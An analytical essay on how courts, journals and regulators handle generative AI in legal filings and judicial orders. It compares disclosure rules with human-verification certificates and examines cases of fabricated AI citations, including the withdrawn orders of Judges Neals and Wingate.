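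### Why filers stay silent

CBA National's explanation was that hardly anyone seemed to have read the notice. The lawyer in *Hussein* did not mention it even when arguing about his own penalty. Ignorance of the notice is more plausible for people who represent themselves and may use the court only once than for immigration lawyers who file there regularly. It also does not explain Choi's silence.

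Other filers may know about the notice but doubt that it covers what they did. In May 2025, a year after the revision, an intellectual property lawyer on the bar association's liaison committee was still asking when a declaration was required. According to the minutes, changing uses of AI continue to "blur boundaries". A lawyer who pastes in a chatbot's sentence must declare it, but may be exempt if they consider the suggestion and type the same words themselves. Diner said that the rule covers a chatbot's list of cases but not legal research software, so it is unclear whether it covers research software with a built-in chatbot. Such doubt could explain many missing declarations, but not those of people who paste in whole paragraphs.

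Some lawyers think that checking the text should be enough. Sookman, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, saw no "cogent reasons" for a declaration once a human had properly verified the content. The objection has some force because the signer is already responsible for every word. Diner rejected this view, saying that even verified AI content must be declared so that the other side and the judge's clerks can check it too. If lawyers who share Sookman's view do verify their filings, omitting the declaration does little harm to accuracy, but it still makes undeclared filings harder to interpret.

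Filers may also fear suspicion, which experiments on trust have examined more directly. Crampton's promise that a declaration will lead to no adverse inference applies only to the court. He has said that he wants the other parties to read declared filings with "much greater care", and those parties have an incentive to use what they find. A judge can also keep the promise and still have a clerk check every citation. An honest filer therefore gets extra scrutiny for declaring, and no obvious benefit.

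Nobody seems to have surveyed the court's filers about why they leave out declarations, so any ranking of the reasons is partly guesswork. But incentives alone could explain most of the missing declarations among lawyers who know the rule. A lawyer who checks the text carefully is unlikely to get caught without a declaration, while one who doesn't check runs a greater risk but may not realise that the text cites a fake case. Among people without lawyers, not knowing the rule probably matters more.

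### Declarations in scientific journals

Many scientific journals also require authors to disclose AI use. Journals offer a useful comparison because researchers can estimate AI use from the text of papers and compare it with what authors declare.

Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025). About 70 percent of the journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. Estimated AI use rose sharply, and there was no significant difference between journals with a policy and those without one. He and Bu also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found explicit disclosures in only 76, or 0.1 percent.

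That 0.1 percent is a share of all the papers, not just those written with AI. If a fifth of the papers were written with AI, 76 disclosures would mean a compliance rate of about 0.5 percent. That is still several times the Federal Court's rate on the same assumption, though both rates are tiny.

The American Association for Cancer Research found much better compliance in its journals. According to a 2025 report in *Nature*, the association ran a detector from Pangram Labs on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten journals between 2021 and 2024. The detector flagged 23 percent of the 2024 abstracts as probably containing AI-generated text. Fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, although the association required them to.

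Detector error affects these estimates, but it probably does not explain the gap. The association's sample began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the flags increased after that date. If the detector had mostly been mistaking human writing for AI, it should have flagged the older abstracts about as often as the newer ones.

The two studies are not directly comparable because He and Bu looked for disclosures in published papers, while the association looked at submissions. An author might tell an editor about AI use without mentioning it in the paper. Asking every author directly may also produce more declarations than expecting AI users to volunteer them. The Federal Court could test this by adding a yes-or-no question about AI to its online filing system. Judge Wang's certification requirement in Colorado is based on a similar idea.

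### Detectors as enforcement

A court could run the same kind of detector on its filings, but a flag would be much weaker evidence against one person than it is in a study of thousands of papers. The reliability of a flag depends on how many filings contain AI text, which the court doesn't know. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI-written filings and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. If 20 percent of the court's 28,000 filings contain AI text, the detector would flag 5,040 filings correctly and 224 wrongly. If only 1 percent do, it would flag 252 correctly and 277 wrongly, so more than half of the flagged filings would have been written by humans.

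Grossman, Grimm and Brown pointed out that detectors make errors with non-native English, so false accusations might also fall disproportionately on immigrants. Newer detectors may be better, but a court that hears mostly immigration cases would need to test one on its own litigants' writing before relying on it.

Even a perfect detector of AI prose could not determine which filings need a declaration. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases and then writes the argument alone must make a declaration, though the filing may contain no AI-written sentences. Someone who adopts many of a chatbot's edits by hand may be exempt and still produce text that a detector flags. Human readers have the same difficulty. Hicks Morley's *Federal Court Issues Updated Notice Regarding the Use of AI* (2024) suggests that lawyers who take over a case look for signs such as verbose language, vague statements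 and redundant sentences, but these were common in lawyers' writing long before ChatGPT.

For now, judges mostly detect AI through fake citations. CBA National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) counts 138 Canadian decisions in which a court or tribunal identified such citations, with seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 from January to mid-April 2026. In 82 percent of the decisions, people without lawyers had submitted the citations. These figures include only the fakes that somebody noticed and wrote about, and they omit AI-drafted filings with accurate citations.

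A wrong citation is not proof of AI use either. In August 2026, *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* (Mach, 2026) reported that a legal research company had found 38 wrong case codes in nearly 2,500 of the Federal Court's own decisions. The company's co-founder, Tom Macintosh Zheng, treated them as innocent mistakes and worried that readers would blame AI. Diner, now chief justice, said the court would correct the errors. A real case with the wrong code is different from an invented case, but Choi's excuse shows how a litigant can try to pass off an invented case as a real one with the wrong code.

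A detector would be more useful for measuring compliance than for punishing individuals. The court could run one on an anonymous sample of filings, using documents from before November 2022 to estimate the false alarm rate. It could then roughly estimate whether its four declarations came out of a few hundred AI users or several thousand. A judge could also question a lawyer about a flagged filing, although the lawyer in *Hussein* answered only after four directions from the court, which had already found the fake cases.

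Macintosh Zheng, who is building a citation checker, makes a more basic objection in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (2026): a judge can learn from a declaration that someone used AI, but not whether the citations are real. Since September 7, 2026, the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, the tribunal that decides refugee claims, has required more under its *Practice notice*. A party who uses AI to generate or materially change a document's content must declare this and name the person who verified it. A party may not use AI at all to write a claimant's account of what happened to them. If the claim fails and the case goes to the Federal Court, a lawyer can declare AI-generated paragraphs there without naming anyone who checked them.

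## Courts that require checking instead of disclosure

The Tenth Circuit, which held in *Duran v. Carris* that a ghostwriting lawyer must sign the brief, is now the first federal appeals court with a rule on AI. The rule requires a certificate that a human checked the document. It is part of the local rules for 2027, which the court published on November 20, 2026, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules* page. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, for appeals from Colorado, Kansas, Oklahoma, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming.

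Lawyers and pro se litigants may still use AI, but they must certify that every legal authority in the document exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments they are cited for. They must also certify that the document complies with procedural and ethical rules, that it has no improper purpose such as delay, and that the record supports its factual claims. РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a report by a Russian legal news agency that draws on the court's materials and Reuters, describes these rules.

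Much of this list resembles Rule 11, which applies only in federal trial courts, so the Tenth Circuit has in effect written an appellate version. The main difference is that Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, while the new rule lists specific things to check. A lawyer who read a chatbot's draft and found it plausible might argue that this was a reasonable inquiry. That argument wouldn't satisfy the new rule if the draft cited a nonexistent case, because the lawyer couldn't have confirmed that the case exists.

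Whether a decision supports an argument is a matter of judgment, and lawyers were stretching precedents before chatbots existed. If judges treated a certificate as false whenever a lawyer stretched a precedent, they would punish ordinary advocacy, so they will probably use the rule mostly against invented cases and quotations.

### From a struck brief to a lost appeal

The judges can impose sanctions on their own initiative or at the other side's request. According to РАПСИ, they can strike the document, refuse to consider particular arguments, dismiss the appeal or affirm the decision under appeal. They can also impose a fine, make the offender pay the other side's costs, including legal fees, and start disciplinary proceedings against a lawyer, which can end in a reprimand, suspension or loss of the right to practise before the court.

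The court had already used dismissal, the harshest of these measures, without the rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), an employee's case against an Oklahoma city, the Tenth Circuit gave this sanction as an alternative ground for ending her appeal. It also ordered her to state under penalty of perjury, in any future filing, whether she had used generative AI, and to verify that every case she cited was real.

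Two months later, the court sanctioned Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer who had used ChatGPT to draft a brief in her own suit against Frontier Airlines. The brief cited several nonexistent cases. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that the judges sanctioned her $1,000 and sent their decision to Maryland's disciplinary authorities. According to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations*, the money went to the other side. The judges declined to dismiss her appeal as a penalty, but she lost it. They held that citing nonexistent cases violated the prohibition on frivolous arguments, so they didn't need a rule on AI to sanction her.

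The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, explained that lawyers must already check their filings, but that the court keeps receiving AI-generated material that nobody has checked, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the draft rule.

The draft added two sanctions to the court's list: striking the document and treating the affected issue as waived. Waiver lets the judges match the penalty to the violation. If a brief raises three issues and supports one with two invented cases, the judges can treat that issue as waived and decide the other two. Previously, they might have had to choose between a small fine and dismissing the whole appeal.

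But waiver may punish the client for the lawyer's mistake. If the lawyer failed to check the citations, the client loses the issue, even if the argument was sound and a real case would have supported it. Rule 11 protects represented clients from money sanctions for their lawyers' baseless legal arguments. Under the new rule, the judges can sanction the lawyer who signed, the client or both. That client could sue the lawyer for malpractice, but would have to show that they would otherwise have won the issue.

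### Who has to certify

The certificate's effect depends on whether every filer must provide it or only those who used AI. The September draft required it only for documents prepared with AI. Descriptions of the final rule are inconsistent on this point. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes mandatory human review of filings "that use artificial intelligence", but then writes that attorneys and pro se parties must certify all cited authorities and quotations, without mentioning AI as a condition. РАПСИ's account has the same inconsistency. The final rule probably kept the condition, since the court received only a few public comments.

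If the certificate did survive, it would itself disclose the filer's use of AI to the judge and the other side. Filers would therefore have the same reason to leave it off as litigants in Canada's Federal Court have to omit a declaration. The Tenth Circuit would at least get more useful information from those who comply, because they would also promise that a human has checked the text.

If every filer must certify that they checked the filing, the certificate doesn't show whether they used AI. It applies equally to a paralegal's careless draft, a ghostwriting lawyer's brief and a chatbot's text. Nobody has to decide whether a grammar checker counts as generative AI, and careful AI users attract no extra suspicion. The drawback is that lawyers who have never used AI must make one more statement about checks they should already be making. The Fifth Circuit's abandoned proposal, whose text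 The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, also applied to every filer, but it would have required each one to say whether they had used AI.

The order in *Moore* kept the two demands separate, since she must verify her citations whatever she says about AI.

### Oklahoma, Florida, Connecticut and New York

The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, has the clearest rule that requires checking without disclosure. *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires a party or lawyer who drafts with generative AI to ensure that any portion the AI produced or modified "has been verified as accurate by a person responsible for the document". The filer does not have to declare the use of AI or certify the check. The penalties include waiver of the affected issue, striking the document and a finding of contempt.

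Rule 1.17 defines generative AI broadly, as any AI that generates content or data in response to a prompt or query. That would include the AI-written answers in a search engine. In a disclosure rule, this definition would leave lawyers unsure which searches to declare. Oklahoma's rule only requires them to check what they take from the answers, which they should do anyway. It also requires someone who is responsible for the document to do the check, whereas Judge Wang's certificate in Colorado allows "another human" to do it.

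But the judges in Oklahoma can't tell whether a lawyer has followed the rule until someone looks up the cases in the brief. Because the court hears criminal appeals, a defendant could lose a chance at a new trial if an issue is waived. The defendant could then argue that the lawyer was ineffective, which would give the courts a second dispute to resolve.

Several of Florida's circuit courts had required filers to disclose AI use and certify their citations. *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026) reports that the state's justices called these orders reasonable but complained of a "patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations". In response, they amended Rule 2.515, the state's rule on signatures, in May 2026. Since June 15, lawyers have had to certify that the cases they cite exist and that they have cited them accurately.

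Rabb describes no duty to declare AI use. The justices wrote that they wanted a uniform approach to disclosure and certification, so the amendment presumably replaces the local disclosure orders. If so, Florida requires a label on a motion that a lawyer drafts for a pro se litigant but not on one that a chatbot drafts, even though the lawyer could lose their licence and is less likely to invent a case.

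According to Rabb, only lawyers have to certify, but judges can sanction both lawyers and self-represented people for citing bogus cases. Without a certificate to give them some warning, self-represented people might first learn of the duty to check their citations from a sanctions order.

Connecticut's state judges adopted a verification requirement in June 2026 that covers all filers, including those without a lawyer. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, filers must independently verify any citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, and those who do not may lose the case. Law360 mentions no duty to disclose AI use. The absence of such a duty would be consistent with the state bar's 2010 decision to stop requiring disclosure of ghostwriting.

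Connecticut's requirement is more demanding than a citation check because it also covers evidence. Anyone can look up a case in a database, but a filer can check an AI-written summary of a witness's account or an AI-enhanced photograph only by comparing it with the original. The other side can't repeat that comparison without knowing that AI was involved. Disclosure therefore seems more useful for evidence than for citations. The judges in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, apparently concluded the same, since they limited their disclosure rule to evidence.

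In 1990, the New York State Bar Association wanted ghostwriting lawyers to put their names on court papers. Its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, treat verifying AI-assisted work as part of a lawyer's diligence and deal with court submissions under candor and accuracy. A bar association cannot override a judge's order, so a lawyer in Manhattan's federal court must still follow the disclosure requirements of judges such as Cronan and Broderick.

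Some courts require both checking and disclosure. The Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires filers in this Kansas court to check AI-generated material against reliable sources and disclose it on the first page. Kansans who appeal a federal case to the Tenth Circuit instead certify that a human did the checking.

### Human review in place of a label

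For published text, the European Union requires disclosure by default but accepts human review instead. Under Article 50(4) of its AI Act, anyone who professionally uses an AI system to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime are also exempt. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the date the article starts to apply. Violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

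Suppose a chatbot drafts a city council's notice about changes to housing benefits. The council must label the notice if its software posts it automatically, but not if an official reads and corrects it and the council takes editorial responsibility. Readers who see the label therefore learn that perhaps nobody checked the notice. A judge in Canada's Federal Court can't learn this from a declaration of AI use, because careful and careless users must make the same one.

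That advantage depends on how thorough the review is. The article sets no minimum, so an official could skim the notice for thirty seconds and claim the exemption, and the reader would see the same unlabelled text as after a careful review. Publishers have an incentive to do this if they think a label will make readers trust them less. But the exemption does require someone to hold editorial responsibility, so readers know whom to blame if the notice is wrong.

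The same paragraph requires publishers to label a deepfake (a realistic but false image, recording or video) even if a human has reviewed it. This distinction makes sense because a reviewer can correct a false sentence before publication, but a deepfake of a real person is misleading even if the reviewer knows it is fake.

The article probably does not cover most court filings, since lawyers file briefs to persuade judges, not to inform the public, but its approach would be easy to adapt. A court could require a label only on documents whose signer has not personally checked the citations. Nobody would want to file a document with that label, so in practice the rule would require signers to check.

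### The 2026 decline

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches lawyers to analyse data, has the best available figures on whether any of this works. Since April 2025, he has kept a worldwide database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other hallucinated content. By late November 2026, it contained 2,334 cases. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives his counts for the year:

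| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to about November 23 | 117 |

The count fell by 19 percent between the first and third quarters. If the fourth quarter continues at the same pace, it will end with about 200 cases, less than half as many as the first.

The latest figures will probably rise, however, because some decisions take time to find. In early June, Rabb reported more than 1,500 cases in the database. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, the database now includes about 1,700 cases decided by then, which suggests that Charlotin added perhaps 100 or 200 of them after Rabb's report. A similar number of late additions could offset much of the decline up to the third quarter, though probably not all of the drop in the fourth.

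The United Kingdom may be an exception to the trend. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, tracks confirmed and suspected cases there. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) lists 76 as of September 3, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 less than eight weeks later. He may have found older cases, so this isn't strong evidence of an increase, but it doesn't look like a decline.

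Charlotin attributes the worldwide decline largely to better AI models and tools. Henderson reports that Charlotin also credits greater awareness of hallucinations. The new verification rules are a less likely explanation, because the count was already falling before Florida's and Connecticut's rules began in June, and the Tenth Circuit's has not begun. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they discuss, so many of the third-quarter cases must involve documents filed before June. Standing orders have existed since 2023, and cases increased for most of that time.

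Courts may still be partly responsible for the awareness. A lawyer who reads that a colleague has been suspended, or that a court has adopted a new rule, has a reason to check the next brief. But this effect would extend well beyond the courts that adopted the rules, and news of a sanction under Rule 11 would have just as strong an effect.

Charlotin does not regard hallucinations as a major problem. He told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". His database includes only the cases in which a judge noticed a hallucination and wrote about it, but even several times that number would be a small share of the world's court filings.

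If models continue to improve, the errors that remain will be harder to catch with a certificate. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes AI mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. A lawyer could truthfully certify a brief that cites only real cases but omits the best argument. Hicks also reports that most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Her organisation, the Free Law Project, offers them free tools for checking AI's work against court records. They can use these tools to find out whether a case exists, but they may still struggle to tell whether it supports their argument.

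### Boilerplate or leverage

One objection to a certificate is that lawyers will treat it as boilerplate. A law firm can put the paragraph into its template for briefs, or a lawyer can ask a chatbot to add it. Lawyers who don't read the cases they cite may file the certificate without reading it.

*Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025) suggests that the objection is more than speculation. Lawyers submitted a series of AI-assisted filings to the federal court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, whose guidelines required them to disclose and certify their AI use. The problems extended to a motion asking the court to sanction someone else. The court, which wrote that "trust must be earned through verification", needed two hearings and a review of affidavits and testimony to find that the lawyers had violated both Rule 11 and the guidelines.

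A certificate would be harder to ignore if the filer had to list every authority and state who looked it up and when. A Colorado federal court ordered something similar in *Hanson*, but only for plaintiffs who had already filed problematic citations. Requiring this of every filer could add an hour of clerical work to a long brief, and a dishonest filer could ask a chatbot to complete the list.

Defenders of certificates can answer that certificates make sanctions easier to impose even if nobody reads them. Without one, a lawyer who cites a fake case can argue that relying on a reputable research tool was a reasonable inquiry, much as the lawyer in *Hussein* said he had trusted Visto.ai. A lawyer who certified that a human confirmed every case can't make that argument, so the judge doesn't need to decide how much inquiry was reasonable.

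This is an advantage, but judges seem to have managed without it. Amarsingh and Moore both faced sanctions before the Tenth Circuit had its rule, and in *Mattox* the lawyers had violated Rule 11 as well as the guidelines. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough*, an article opposing AI labels, notes that Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for unverified ChatGPT citations as early as November 2023. Certificates would help most when the lawyer denies everything, since no one would have to prove where the citation came from.

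They might also make the other side less careful, if lawyers assume that certified citations are real. Some judges have already made that assumption risky. The ABA Journal reports that the Seventh Circuit and a federal court in Mississippi recently faulted lawyers for failing to catch fake citations in their opponents' filings. Wilkinson, a Philadelphia lawyer on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, called it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate, but warned that a disappointed judge may deny them the relief they want. If this approach spreads, lawyers on both sides will be responsible for checking each citation, and they will not need to know whether AI wrote the brief.

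Researchers could use the Tenth Circuit's rule to measure the effect of a certificate. They could take a random sample of briefs from before and after January 1, 2027, check every citation against a database, and compare the change in the rate of fake citations with the change in appeals courts without such a rule. They would not need to know who had used AI, information that Canada's Federal Court lacks. The sample would have to be large, because fake citations are rare and apparently becoming rarer.

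## Judges whose orders were drafted by someone else

The Tenth Circuit will require a certificate for lawyers' briefs but not for its own judges' opinions. Judges have always signed text that other people drafted, and lawyers mostly accept this. But in 2025, two federal judges each withdrew an order after lawyers found invented quotations in it. Each judge later acknowledged that someone on his staff had used AI.

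### Law clerks and winning parties

A law clerk is typically a recent law graduate who works for one judge for a year or two, doing research and often writing first drafts of opinions. The clerk's name does not appear on the opinion. Lawyers know that clerks draft opinions, so nobody is deceived about the general practice, but lawyers cannot tell which paragraphs a clerk wrote. The judge is supposed to check the draft and is solely responsible for it.

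After a trial without a jury, a federal judge must set out findings of fact, and some judges ask the winning side's lawyer to propose them. The losing side usually knows who wrote the proposal, but someone who later reads only the signed findings does not.

The leading case on this practice is *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson, a teacher, sued a North Carolina city that had hired a younger man instead of her to run its recreation programme. The trial judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won and asked her lawyer to draft the findings. An appeals court distrusted this procedure, examined the evidence closely and ruled for the city.

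The Supreme Court reversed. The justices criticised judges who adopt a winner's findings word for word, especially findings that state conclusions without citing evidence. A lawyer who already knows that the judge has decided for the client is also tempted to exaggerate. But the justices held that even findings copied verbatim are the court's own, and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous. Under that standard, the appeals court must accept a plausible finding even if it would have decided differently. In any case, Anderson's judge had let the city object to the draft, and his final findings differed considerably from it.

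The justices' reasons for deferring to trial judges explain most of this apparent inconsistency. Trial judges see the witnesses and have experience in finding facts, and repeating the fact-finding on appeal would be expensive. These reasons apply no matter who drafted the order, provided that the judge really made the decision. The Georgia Supreme Court was stricter about the AI-drafted order in Hannah Payne's case, demanding a replacement that neither side had prepared.

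### Judge Neals and the intern

Investors sued CorMedix, a drug company, in federal court in New Jersey, and the defendants asked Judge Julien Neals to dismiss the case. He issued an opinion on June 30, 2025, and on July 22 the defendants' lawyers sent him a letter listing its errors. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later described the errors in his own letter. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made. It also attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and described motions to dismiss as denied when judges had granted them.

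The next day, Neals said publicly that the opinion had been "entered in error" and had the clerk remove it from the docket, the court's public record of the case. Reuters then quoted an unnamed person who said that a temporary assistant had used AI. In August, Neals issued a new opinion denying the motion to dismiss. A footnote acknowledged that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but did not mention AI. Grassley complained, wrongly, that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one.

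Neals (2025) gave his account in an October 20 letter to the head of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, who passed it on to Grassley. He wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure, violating both his own policy and the law school's. An early draft then went onto the docket without the usual levels of review, which include cite checking. Neals did not explain how legal research had produced invented statements attributed to the defendants.

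Neals's ban on using generative AI for research or drafting had been oral. He put it in writing and strengthened his review process. A written ban should help with interns who hadn't heard of the oral one, but this intern had also broken the law school's strict policy. The written ban may also give the next intern who uses ChatGPT more reason to hide it. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain from embracing AI.

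A rule requiring judges to disclose AI use would probably not have exposed the intern's use of ChatGPT, because Neals apparently did not know about it. He could have declared in good faith that his chambers had not used AI. A rule like Judge Wang's in Colorado, under which everyone who contributes to the drafting must sign, would have been more useful. If Neals had required this of his own staff, the intern would have had to admit using ChatGPT or sign a false statement.

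### Judge Wingate's restraining order

The Mississippi case concerned House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students and others sued to stop it. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law until he could consider the matter more fully.

Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the errors in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants who had not been sued. It misquoted the law as containing phrases such as "critical race theory". It also cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

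State lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order on July 23 with a corrected version that bore the original date, and took the first version off the public docket. When the state asked him to restore it, he refused. In an August 1 order, he called the errors "clerical" and added that "[n]o further explanation is warranted", according to Grassley's letter to Wingate (2025).

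Wingate (2025) gave his explanation in October, after Grassley asked for one. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. That description is odd because the parties' names are on the docket and the order got them wrong. As in New Jersey, he wrote, an early draft had been docketed without the usual review. He now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and has all cited cases printed from Westlaw, a legal database, and attached to the final draft. By "clerical" he had meant that his chambers failed to confirm some information, not that the legal reasoning was wrong.

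The two judges' letters, dated one day apart, contain several nearly identical sentences, including the claim that the order "was an early draft that had not gone through the standard review process". One judge may have borrowed from the other, or both may have started from a common draft. Each is still answerable for what he signed, and both accounts may be true, but the resemblance makes the letters less convincing as independent accounts of the same failure.

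Wingate's letter did not mention another error. At oral argument in the appeal, Fifth Circuit judges found that the corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. The fake citation casts doubt on the claim that the errors came from skipping the review, because either the usual review missed it in the corrected order or Wingate's chambers skipped the review twice.

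By then, Wingate had issued a preliminary injunction to block the law during the lawsuit. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated it and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". He faulted Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedent as well as for the fabrications, so the injunction might have been vacated even without the AI errors. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the opinion's final paragraph, which contains the court's instructions.

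### Rules for the courts' own use

On July 31, 2025, one day before Wingate refused to explain his order, the federal judiciary sent its judges and staff interim guidance on AI. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it to Grassley in October. The guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces. Users are also accountable for any work done with its help. The only recommendation on disclosure is that they consider whether to reveal their use of AI and to whom, so a judge can follow the guidance without telling anyone.

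Each court sets its own more specific rules. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas told Law360 (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. A litigant would therefore need to check the local policy, and perhaps the judge's own, to know whether to expect a disclosure.

Canada's Federal Court makes a firmer promise, but to the public rather than to the parties in a case. Under its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the court will not use AI in making its judgments and orders without first holding public consultations. The promise covers the reasons for a decision as well as the outcome. It does not require a judge to notify the parties, before or after a consultation.

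It is also unclear which uses of AI the promise covers. In its policy, the court refers to "AI, and more specifically automated decision-making tools", and reminds judges and law clerks to verify any AI output they want to use in their work. A clerk who asks a chatbot for cases and then drafts a judgment alone has arguably not used AI to make it, but a litigant who did the same for a brief would have to declare it under the court's notice. Similarly, litigants generally have to declare AI translations of decisions, while the court's own translators use AI tools to help them translate. The court discloses this in its policy, which does not require a label on each translation.

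New York's state courts adopted an interim policy on AI in October 2025. According to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*, the seven-page policy binds all judges and other employees of the state court system, specifying which kinds of AI models they may use and setting some limits on that use. It does not appear to require judges to tell the parties when they use AI. The policy consists mainly of internal controls, which could prevent some errors but would not help a litigant find out whether a particular decision involved AI.

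These gaps matter more if judges use AI often. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges. A majority of the 112 who replied used AI at least occasionally in their work. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the share among all federal judges could be lower. But unless it is far lower, AI use in chambers is no longer unusual.

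### Who holds a judge to account

Rule 11 applies to papers that lawyers and litigants present to a court, so it cannot be used to sanction a judge for an order. Federal judges also serve for life unless Congress removes them. People can file misconduct complaints against them, but generally not because a decision was wrong. The losing side can still appeal, anyone can criticise the judge's published reasons, and a judge who makes serious mistakes may lose the respect of colleagues and lawyers.

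Grassley thought this arrangement was easier on judges than on lawyers. In another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities got into a brief. Wingate gave no explanation of his own until a senator wrote to him, and he did not give it under oath. In a speech reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley argued that judges cannot shift the blame to an intern or a law clerk, because judges put their names on their orders and a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal.

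The Fifth Circuit held Wingate to account to some extent. It criticised him harshly in public and took the case away from him, which it rarely does, but it imposed no sanction. The practical burden fell on the plaintiffs. They lost their injunction, so Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, and they have to persuade a new judge.

There is a good argument that disclosure matters more for orders than for briefs, because appeal and criticism are almost the only checks on a judge. The opponent and the judge are both likely to check a brief, but the losing side may be the only one to check an order, and if it finds errors it has to accuse the person who is still deciding its case. Both sets of errors came to light because well-resourced defendants, a company and a state, compared the orders with the record. Grassley feared that the errors might never have come out if the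 loser had been poor or had no lawyer. With a notice that AI had helped with the draft, such a litigant would at least know to look up the cases.

Disclosure could also protect the parties' right to respond. According to Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, a judge who obtains information or analysis from an AI tool risks relying on outside material that the parties have had no chance to rebut. A law clerk's research carries a similar risk, but a chatbot can introduce a factual claim without any visible source, and neither side will know there is a claim to answer.

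The usual reply is that readers can test a judge's reasons whoever drafted them. An order that cites a nonexistent case is wrong whether an intern, a chatbot or the judge invented the case. The events of 2025 support this reply, because the lawyers in both cases found the errors without any declaration, and the judges withdrew the orders months before they publicly acknowledged that AI was involved. *Anderson* supports it too, since the justices did not make an appeals court's standard of review depend on who wrote the findings.

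This reply works well for citations and legal arguments, which an appeals court examines afresh, but less well for findings of fact. A chatbot might draft a fluent paragraph explaining why a judge found one witness more credible than another. An appeals court will accept the paragraph if it is plausible, and chatbots are very good at writing plausible paragraphs. The court defers because it assumes that the judge watched both witnesses and weighed what they said. That assumption holds if the judge formed a view and used the chatbot to express it. The court has no good reason to defer if the judge adopted the chatbot's conclusion, but the paragraph could be identical in either case.

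Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that a Fifth Circuit judge asked at oral argument whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision. Even readers who test the reasons in an order cannot tell from the text which of them persuaded the judge who issued it.

A label such as "AI assisted in drafting this order" would not settle that question either. The parties would need to know what the tool did and whether the judge had reached a decision before using it. Judges may resist disclosing this, because they traditionally keep their deliberations with law clerks confidential. It seems more practical to have judges disclose AI use only when it helped to assess evidence or supplied facts from outside the record, and verify any other AI-assisted work without labeling it.

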